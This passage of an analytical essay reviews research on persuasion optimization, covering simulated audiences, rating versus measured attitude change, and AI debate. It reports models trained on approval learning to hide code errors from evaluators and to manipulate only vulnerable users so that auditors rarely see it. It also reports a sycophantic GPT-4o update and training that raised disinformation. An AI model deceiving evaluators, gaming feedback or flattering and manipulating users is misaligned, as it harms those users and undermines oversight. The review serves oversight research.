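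Selection here was only best-of-2, which is about an eighth as strong as best-of-12 on Gao and colleagues' measure. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the fictional readers' comments. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of contests.

GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct before and after training. The table gives the percentage it flagged in the text-feedback runs.

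| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

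The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The simpler training method raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57.1%, but that is an increase from roughly 9 pitches to 15, which chance could easily produce. Those pitches won only 50.1% of their contests, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no gain in sales.

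Selection cannot easily explain the whole rise in Qwen's disinformation either. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the frequency of a rare feature, even if the post that contains it always wins. If training only reproduced the features of winning posts, the rate should have risen no higher than about 3.3%. The rest of the rise may be chance or a side effect of the fine-tuning. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while containing disinformation less often.

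"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source text. This measure would include true statistics from the model's memory and miss false stories without numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. With this audience, disinformation in speeches did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose by 9.2% on average, but only because of a large increase in one of the four combinations of model and training method.

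Populist language increased far more consistently, by between 6% and 25% across both models, both training methods and both audiences. A logical check could catch an invented casualty figure by comparing it with the article, but a phrase such as "fight for the people" contains no claim to check. So the most reliable effect of selection in this study was to increase language that a logical check would mostly let through. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because populist language was already common, which makes a change easier to detect. Some of it may also have been a fair statement of what the candidate stood for.

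For the sales task, El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between Llama's pitches from before and after training, for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, but the same people judged many pairs, so the statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than they report.

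Deception can explain very little of that preference. GPT-4o flagged only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches for misrepresentation, or about one in a set of 49, and nearly as many before training. People must have been responding mainly to other differences, such as a clearer account of the product or a more enthusiastic tone.

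## Do tactics learned on models of people work on people?

In the sales experiment from *Moloch's Bargain*, people preferred the trained model's pitches about as often as the simulated customers did. But the training only chose between two versions of a pitch. A search through more versions has more chances to find a weakness that the simulated audience has and people lack. A persuader that exploits such a weakness will do well in training but worse with people. How much searching it takes for this to happen depends on how closely the simulated audience's reactions match those of people.

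### Which replies change a mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, they mark it with a delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to compare people with language models. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one with a delta and one without. Eight models played the person who had written the post, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed that person's view.

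Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the poster's verdict in about 59% of cases, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, in about 54%. Their Cohen's kappa scores were 0.178 and 0.079, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' verdicts agreed with one another considerably more than with people's. A persuader that works on a second or third model, as Cheng and You's did, may therefore still fail on people.

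The table shows how several features of a reply were related to success. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not found in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
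| Inclusive words such as "we" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Optimizing messages against these models would favor long messages with links, and both features are also associated with success among people. But it would also favor staying close to the poster's own vocabulary, whereas people respond better to new words. It would do little to favor definitive wording, so if such wording does sway people, optimizing against a simulated audience would miss that tactic.

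Emotional appeals also seem to work less well on the models than on people. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the poster's mind 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When replies combined emotion with an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, the models accepted 49% and people accepted 43%. A model trained to persuade simulated audiences could therefore rely too much on credibility and too little on emotion when it addresses people.

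Some of the disagreement may come from the verdicts rather than from how models reason. Each verdict came from one person, and another person with the same opinion might also have disagreed with it. Chen and colleagues had no such second person to compare with the models. A reply without a delta may also have persuaded the poster after further discussion. Individual quirks should affect the comparison of features less, because they should partly average out over thousands of replies.

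The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Its accuracy hardly changed. A developer's choice between these prompts therefore affects how easily the simulated audience is persuaded. In the Old Bailey experiment, there was more fabrication when the juror was harder to persuade.

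### Forecasting a change of mind

A developer could instead ask a model to forecast how much a real person's belief will change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested such forecasts on conversations in which 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to spend money or to depend on it. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

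Four models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Giving the models the person's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

These correlations are less useful than they sound. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22. GPT-4o's error was 20.0 points and Llama 3.1's was 21.9. The models also had information that an optimizer lacks when it chooses a message. They could read the person's replies, and a reply like "good point" suggests that the person was persuaded. The first rating also helps, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Predicting which of several unsent drafts will persuade a given person is probably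 harder.

Shen and colleagues also ran nine existing measures of manipulation or persuasion on the conversations. Only one, an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, was significantly related to the size of the change in belief, with a correlation of 0.14. The correlations for measures of deceptive or manipulative language were close to zero. A developer who penalizes the language these measures detect may get less of it without limiting how much the model changes people's beliefs.

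### A listener that yields to repetition

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and report their belief after every message. The participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs hardly changed, while the other's shifted by about 44 points out of 100, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back.

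The researchers compared these people with three simulated listeners. The first was a language model with ordinary instructions to play the part. The second was the same but had a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third kept the map outside the language model as a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. It split each message into separate claims, adjusted the probability of each belief related to a claim, and then wrote a reply that matched the adjusted beliefs.

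To test whether the simulated listeners were too easy to persuade, the researchers built a persuader that only repeated, turn after turn, that the claim was true (or false). They compared it with five recent commercial and open models. It ranked second against the ordinary simulated listener, first against the listener with the map in its prompt, and last against the Bayesian network. An optimizer trained on either of the first two listeners could therefore learn to persuade without giving arguments.

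Repetition makes statements seem truer to people, but Moore and colleagues did not test the repetitive persuader on them. Still, it would be very surprising if it persuaded people better than GPT-5's arguments did. Messages that appealed to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in their small sample of 32 people and in 750 debates from an earlier study. On ChangeMyView, language models gave appeals to credibility more weight than people did.

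The Bayesian network looks like a better stand-in for people, but the evidence is thin. A language model rated how human each conversation seemed, and gave those with the Bayesian network 81 out of 100, those with real people 80, and those with the other two simulated listeners about 64. A stricter test, which covered only one claim, compared each simulated listener's final beliefs and changes in belief with those of a real person who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian network and 14.5 for each of the other two.

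Other people did slightly worse, at 15.1 points. This can happen because a guess near the average is usually closer to a random person's reaction than a second random person's reaction is. The test therefore provides little evidence about which listener reacts most like a human.

### An adversary that steered real people

The clearest case of transfer is an older study that involves no arguments. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, using data collected under ordinary conditions. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

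In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and a smiley face worth one cent appeared when they won. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one of the squares, the target, more often. Before each choice, it set which squares, if any, would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the rewards.

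The adversary steered people toward the target square by controlling which rewards they saw. It rewarded the target several times in a row at the start, then less often, because people kept choosing it anyway. It used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that square. If someone switched to the other square, it briefly gave more rewards on the target to bring them back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try on the other square, so the adversary placed that square's rewards right after such tries, when these players would miss them.

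The next table shows why the model of people mattered. A Q-learner is a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option.

| Adversary trained to steer | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Model of people | Real people | 70% |
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |
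| Model of people | Q-learners | 55.2% |

The adversary trained on a model of people had about three quarters as much influence over real people as over the model, measured from the 50% baseline. An adversary trained on Q-learners had less than a third as much influence over the model of people as the adversary trained on that model. Tactics fitted to Q-learners mostly failed to work on that model, even though Q-learners are a reasonable first guess at how people learn from rewards.

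The adversary exploited different habits in the other two tasks. In one, people pressed a key for a common shape and held back for a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it moved more of the rare ones towards the end, when people make more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the other task, people could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. An adversary rewarded for maximizing its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The same method produced fairer outcomes when the adversary was rewarded for equal earnings instead.

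Dezfouli and colleagues regard these habits as generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases, but that label is debatable in the task with two squares. Choosing the square that has rewarded them more often is sensible, and participants had no reason to suspect that something was placing rewards where they would not look. The adversary misled them by selecting what they saw, much as the drug company did with its favorable trial.

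### Models against intuition

The task with the squares came from a contest described in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Academic teams were asked to design reward schedules that would bias people towards one of two equally rewarded options, and could rely on psychological principles or on a quantitative model of choice. With 100 trials and 25 rewards for each option, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. That is far too many to test on people, but an optimizer can explore them using a model.

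*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the model-based approach was the most successful. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition* attributes the best schedule to a model called CATIE, named after the habits it combines: contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. But in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS*, another team says that its own entry, built on the idea that people are drawn to predictable patterns, beat all the others by getting people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The two accounts may describe different parts of the contest. The RaCaS figure is almost the same as that of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, so a good psychological idea may do about as well in this task as a learned model.

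### From smiley faces to arguments

Steering choices and persuading by argument follow the same basic procedure. Someone fits a model to human behavior, searches for inputs that move the model, and hopes that people will react the same way. Both run into extremal Goodhart, because the search may push the model into situations its training data never covered. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small to limit this problem, and suggested repeatedly testing the adversary on people, retraining the model on their responses, and searching again.

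The adversary in the squares experiment had only four options on each trial, so ordinary data covered much of what it could do, whereas a persuader can write almost anything, including things that no one in the training data ever read. The task also involved no claims. Participants had no earlier opinion to defend, could not ask for evidence or argue back, and had only cents at stake. The experiment shows that an optimizer can learn real regularities in human behavior from a model, but not whether an optimizer of arguments would find good reasons or ways to exploit biases.

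The most important difference may be how the models were built. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted theirs to hundreds of people doing the same task, while most simulated audiences are general-purpose language models told to play a part. The closest equivalent in persuasion is the reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained on real conversations. It made open models more persuasive to new people, so persuasive tactics learned on a model can work on people when the model has learned from people and the search is weak.

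Moore and colleagues leave to future work whether persuaders produced by stronger searches can persuade people and not only simulators. Testing the same persuader on people at several stages of its training would show when further gains against the simulator stop making it more persuasive to people.

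## Raters' judgments compared with measured change

Simulated audiences are a recent substitute for measuring attitude change, but health campaigns have long used a simpler one. They show people draft messages and ask how persuasive they find each one. One person can rate a dozen drafts in a sitting, whereas measuring attitude change takes a control group and a separate group for each draft.

Measuring attitude change is far more expensive than collecting ratings. If two messages differ in effect by 0.2 standard deviations, a tester needs about 390 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ratings are a good substitute only if the messages people find persuasive are the ones that persuade them. Otherwise, a search that uses ratings will select different features from one that uses attitude change.

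### How often ratings pick the better message

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (2018) collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had both asked people how persuasive two messages seemed and measured how persuasive they actually were. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of cases, which was not significantly different from chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a true rate from 50% to 66%. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, and the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.05, practically zero.

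Part of the problem is that messages often differ little in persuasiveness. The review by O'Keefe and Hoeken, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that design choices such as whether to tell a story have small and inconsistent effects. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

When differences are this small, a test of actual effects will sometimes pick the wrong message too, which makes raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose the true differences between paired messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 100 people see each message. A perfect judge would then agree with the test only about 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, though, raters who agree with the test 58% of the time would still identify the truly better message only about 60% of the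 time.

In *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes*, smokers and nonsmokers each saw one of four warnings or an advertisement for bottled water. People rated the warning about formaldehyde 6.7 for perceived effectiveness and the other three between 5.7 and 6.3. The formaldehyde warning also aroused the strongest negative emotions, and people found it the most informative. Yet the other warnings did equally well on the measures of actual effectiveness. A campaign that relied on the ratings would have chosen the most alarming message without any measurable gain. We can't tell from the ratings whether people preferred it because it alarmed them or because it informed them.

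### The case for ratings

Many health communication researchers defend ratings, usually by pointing out that people who find a message persuasive also tend to hold the attitude it recommends. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found an average correlation of 0.41 across 40 cases and concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

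O'Keefe replies that this correlation compares people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages. He accepted such correlations as evidence in his 2018 paper, but later called that reasoning "simply wrong". In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, he illustrates the mistake with invented scores for three stories, each read by four people. The scores measure how absorbed the readers were and how much the story persuaded them, but the same problem could arise with ratings of persuasiveness.

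| Story | Average absorption | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 63 |
| B | 67 | 67 |
| C | 63 | 71 |

Within each story, readers who were more absorbed were also more persuaded, and the correlation across all 12 readers is 0.90. A designer who saw only that correlation would choose story A because it was the most absorbing, but it persuaded readers the least of the three.

The correlation between people may arise because some of them were already inclined to change. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and is more likely to quit whether or not the advertisement had any effect. Several studies have found that smokers who already want to quit, or have tried to, rate such advertisements more highly. If this explains the correlation, the ratings reflect the audience more than the advertisement, and an optimizer that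 collected them from a mixed audience could choose messages that please people who already agree.

One possible remedy is to average the ratings for each message, as Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz did in *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements* (2013). In that study, 1,139 smokers each watched four advertisements chosen at random from a set of 100. O'Keefe objects that the smokers reported their intentions to quit only after seeing all four, so the data cannot compare the effects of individual advertisements. This is slightly too strong, because random assignment makes it possible in principle to separate the effects. But only about 46 smokers saw each advertisement, which is too few to rank the advertisements.

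The best evidence for defenders of these ratings is a randomized trial by Ma and colleagues, in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either advertisements against vaping or neutral videos over three weeks. The advertisements were rated higher than the neutral videos at the first visit and left the adolescents less open to vaping by the last visit. Answers about an advertisement's effect on the viewer, such as whether it discouraged them from vaping, predicted openness to vaping much better than answers about whether it was powerful or grabbed their attention. In some of O'Keefe's 151 comparisons, ratings may therefore have failed to match measured persuasion because researchers asked about the message's qualities instead of its effect on the viewer.

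But this was an easy test, since the neutral videos were just black text on a white screen, read aloud by a narrator, and an optimizer has to choose between competent drafts. The trial also made a harder comparison, between advertisements about damage to health and advertisements about addiction. Viewers rated the health advertisements 0.21 standard deviations higher on the better question. Openness to vaping differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, also in the health advertisements' favor, and chance could easily explain that. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take more than 6,000 people per group, so the trial can't settle whether the higher-rated of two serious messages is also the more effective one.

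The dispute affects what researchers conclude about particular techniques, such as microtargeting. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites the vaping trial to justify measuring persuasiveness by asking people to rate advertisements on a five-point scale. The persuasive advantage in its title is therefore an advantage in ratings. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured attitude change, tailoring added only 0.43 points. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the metric alone, but people may well like a message that suits them without being persuaded any more by it.

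### Judging an answer by its appearance

Ratings matter far more now that developers use them to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a language model's answers. Raters usually judge which answer is better and may never be asked about persuasiveness. But they still have to decide whether to believe an answer, so one that convinces them it is good has an advantage.

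For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues asked people to judge answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, generated by models that are now several generations old. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistencies. There was also preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately more assertive.

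Students who compared financial advisers made a similar mistake about confidence. Raters have an additional reason to make it, because they can notice a confident tone at once, while a factual error may take ten minutes to find. Length and formatting are just as easy to notice. Long answers with headings and bullet points look thorough, and a rater with many answers to judge may not check whether they are. But a clear layout can also make an argument easier to check.

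Approval can rise without any improvement in the answer. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, has a 40% chance of noticing the error, and otherwise picks the answer that looks better. If the two look equally good, the rater picks the wrong answer 30% of the time. Making the wrong answer look better raises that to 60%. If the writer makes the error harder to notice, so that the rater's chance of finding it falls to 10%, the rater picks the wrong answer 45% of the time when the two look equally good and 90% when the wrong one looks better.

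More recent experiments suggest that people still misjudge the quality of arguments when they can't check the facts. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one, although beliefs shifted about equally in both directions. Training a model on those ratings would have favored arguments for the conspiracy theory more than training it on belief change.

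### Learning to hide mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. They used standard training methods, whereas some earlier research had used flawed rewards designed for a model to exploit. They compared evaluators' verdicts with the correct answers before and after training, and found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing.

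In the programming task, the evaluators wrote unit tests, which are small checks that a program produces the expected output. After training, the models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed all of these tests. They also made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and their code became less readable.

The last change is the opposite of what research on fluency would predict. Text that is easy to read makes a claim seem truer, but text that is hard to read can hide mistakes, and here the second effect seems to have mattered more. The techniques a search finds therefore depend on the raters' task, since raters who only form an impression reward clarity, while those looking for errors may unintentionally reward obscurity.

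This problem also affects logical checks if people do the checking and the model trains on their verdicts, because training then rewards arguments whose flaws they miss. A check whose results aren't used in training creates less of this pressure, but selecting among many drafts that passed would still favor persuasive errors that the check missed. Tools built to catch deliberate deception may not help much either. Wen and colleagues argue that a tool's success at detecting models deliberately trained to mislead is a poor guide to whether it will detect misleading behavior that training produced unintentionally.

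The later 2026 comparison with elite debaters supports the general concern, though it did not repeat the experiment. Listeners could not tell when a persuader was giving them false claims. They were not professional evaluators and had no set of tests to run, but their failure shows that an audience's approval is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Manipulating the few who respond

Developers can also train on feedback from the people who use a chatbot, such as a thumbs-up after a reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users in settings modeled on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while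 behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A single message sent to everyone is much less likely to develop this way. Suppose a manipulative tactic raises approval by 50 points among the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by 5 points among the rest. Using it on everyone lowers average approval by 3.9 points, so a search among fixed messages would reject it. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can use the tactic only on the vulnerable 2%, which raises average approval by 1 point.

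Targeting also makes the behavior hard to find. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Average scores for manipulative language would barely change, because 98% of conversations don't contain the behavior.

Williams and Carroll treat two obvious remedies, continued safety training and a second model that filters out bad replies, as measures that may only seem promising. The later Old Bailey experiments are somewhat more encouraging, since penalties from an auditing model more than halved the use of the tactics they covered. Both experiments used simulated audiences, so neither can show how many real people would respond to the tactics the models learned.

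### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and acknowledged that such behavior could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

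In its first explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions, along with more safeguards for honesty. It also said that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

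This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback as an experiment would. But the case involved real users, and it fits the prediction that optimizing for immediate approval will produce answers people enjoy at the time.

Approval and attitude change also differ greatly as signals. Someone who is told they were right all along may approve warmly without changing their attitude. Optimizing for approval in a conversation therefore tends to favor agreeing with the listener. A sycophantic chatbot would be bad at persuading skeptics, although it could still make people more certain of what they already believed.

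### The errors each signal invites

A campaign that only wants the message with the largest effect should measure attitudes. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. This is evidence against the idea that choosing messages by their effect on attitudes would usually pick different winners than choosing them by their effect on behavior. The finding doesn't cover clicks, and people can click on a headline out of curiosity without changing their minds.

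Measuring attitude change is substantially better than using ratings to find persuasive messages. In the earlier example with 100 people per message, the best of 12 drafts by measured attitude change would have a true effect about 1.3 standard deviations above the average draft. The best of 12 by ratings would be only about 0.5 above it, even if ratings are as informative as the 58% figure suggests. Selecting by ratings would therefore yield fewer effective ways of exploiting biases, but only because ratings are bad at identifying anything effective, including good reasons. Much of what is selected this way may impress raters without changing anyone's mind.

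Raters may still penalize some tactics that measured change would reward. They can recognize a crude appeal to guilt or a paragraph in capital letters and mark it down, even if it would have worked on them. They are less likely to notice that a statement seems true because they have seen it before. Scoring messages by measured attitude change rewards both kinds of tactic according to how much they change attitudes, whether or not people notice them.

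The more serious problem with measured change is that a message can score well by producing a false belief. In the conspiracy experiments, a reward based on attitude change would have been almost as high when GPT-4o promoted a theory as when it argued against it, as long as the model was free to lie. Such a reward would also encourage overstatement. If the evidence justifies 60% confidence in a claim, a message that leaves readers 95% sure of it scores higher than one that leaves them 60% sure.

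Raters can consider whether a claim is true, although they often get it wrong. A measure of how much a message changes people's views accounts for truth only if the tester knows the right answer and counts movement away from it as a loss. Testers can do this for quiz questions, but seldom for the policies and forecasts that campaigns argue about.

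## Debates where the right answer is known

Reading-test questions have known answers, unlike most questions campaigns argue about. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more expert than themselves use these tests to measure persuasion and accuracy separately. Their experiments can therefore show whether selecting for persuasion makes an audience less accurate.

In the usual design, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a short story without seeing the story. In a debate, two language models that have read the story defend opposite answers. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train safe AI. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

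### Opposite trends

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science fiction stories and a tool that marked whether each quotation came from the story. They made the persuaders stronger in two ways. The more effective was best-of-n, in which GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts without seeing the story. The other was critique, in which a model wrote criticisms of a draft and used the most helpful one to revise it.

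When each argument was the best of 16 drafts, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time in debates and 78% with a lone adviser. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 54%. Without any help, people were right 60% of the time and the models 48%.

The language-model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the advantage of defending the right answer grew, but they became less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so optimization had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones, including by deceptive means.

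Part of the decline is arithmetic. If an adviser argued for the right answer half the time and always convinced the judge, the judge would be right half the time, whatever made the adviser convincing. A judge that agrees with such an adviser 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time.

The rise in debates is more informative because both sides received the same optimization. But the selection was mild. Choosing among 16 drafts scores about 1.8 on the measure Gao and colleagues use, and choosing among 32 was no more persuasive. Human judges also did worse when weaker models debated, although they answered different questions in that test.

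The advantage of truth may also come partly from the debaters' training in honesty. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers and revised the prompts to make concessions less common. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) likewise found that models persuaded best when their assigned position matched their own beliefs. A model that lies readily might gain less from being assigned the right answer.

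### What training rewards with and without an opponent

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went beyond choosing among drafts and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to raise a judge's confidence in the answer the model was assigned, either in debates or as a lone adviser. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original version agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time.

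Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training as a lone adviser raised the share of verdicts in the adviser's favor from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Those last two results together imply that the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rose by the same amount. If its accuracy stayed at the average of 68%, training raised its acceptance of right answers from 54% to 68% and of wrong ones from 18% to 32%. The adviser had learned something that worked equally well for true and false answers, as a non-rational means of persuasion would. Some of the gain may only have corrected the judge's initial tendency to side with the adviser too rarely.

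Training also changed the two groups' speeches in opposite ways. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Trained advisers used 70% fewer quotations, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o's ranking of the different versions of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's ranking. For the advisers, the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned some quirks of the training judge.

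*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar benefit for reinforcement learning from an AI judge's feedback. Without debate, answer accuracy peaked and then fell, in a pattern resembling the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues found. Debate kept the judge accurate during training and prevented this fall.

### Exposing a trick or comparing the evidence

One explanation for these results is that debaters are discouraged from using misleading tactics, such as bluffing, because an opponent may point them out. Another is that judges do better simply because they can compare two cases. Arnesen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by changing what the judge saw.

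| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Comparison without replies accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Replies can account for at most about two points, and those may instead come from the difference in training, because the models in the first three rows were trained as lone advisers. Debates with one speech per side, which allow no replies, also produced judgments as accurate as debates with two speeches per side.

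This is evidence against exposure as the main mechanism in these debates, but the debaters may have been poor at it. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had not adequately rebutted the opponent. A debater who was better at refutation might make bluffing riskier.

Hearing both sides can protect a judge's accuracy even if neither side exposes flaws in the other's case, because the effects of a persuasive technique cancel out when both sides use it. Suppose the case for the right answer impresses the judge by 0.7 units more than the case for the wrong one, and the judge's errors in comparing them have a standard deviation of 1. The judge will be right about 76% of the time. If only the wrong side adopts a confident style that adds 1 unit, accuracy falls to 38%. If both sides adopt it, accuracy returns to 76%.

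But this does not remove levers from the winning messages. A debater who adds one still beats a debater who doesn't, so selection will keep it. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often, and the judges favored length even when the arguments were worse. They had to impose strict word limits because opponents did not make padding a disadvantage. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) also found that rhetorical style could sway language-model judges towards a false answer in debates with one turn per side.

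### When deception overtook reason

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, searched among debating strategies instead of individual arguments. They started with 35 prompts in seven families. The rationality family included "You use logical deduction to win debates", and the deception family included "You invent data". In each generation, they dropped the less successful half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the rest.

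In the run the paper illustrates, rationality improved most and led consistently in the early stages, but deception overtook it in the last two of the 20 generations. One would expect this if effective tricks take longer to find than effective arguments. But each family started with only five prompts, and a two-generation lead in one run may be due to chance. Longer runs would show whether deception stays ahead.

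Reedi and colleagues also compared strategies selected for winning with strategies selected for helping the judge find the right answer. On new questions, the strategies selected for winning often produced at least as many correct judgments. Their advantage was clearest when selection used few questions, sometimes only three, because the strategies selected for accuracy then overfit those questions.

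Across all the strategies in one test, success in debates correlated with judge accuracy at 0.89. I would discount that figure because the test used ten questions and included a family of deliberately inept strategies. A few very bad strategies can produce a strong correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy are unrelated among the good ones. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

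### The missing quotation

The mistakes of Khan and colleagues' human judges show that an opponent can help by bringing out evidence that a lone adviser withholds. In 74% of the errors with a lone adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers often quoted genuine lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided lines that refuted it. The judges could ask questions, but they could infer little when an adviser revealed no contrary evidence, since an honest adviser would have had none to reveal.

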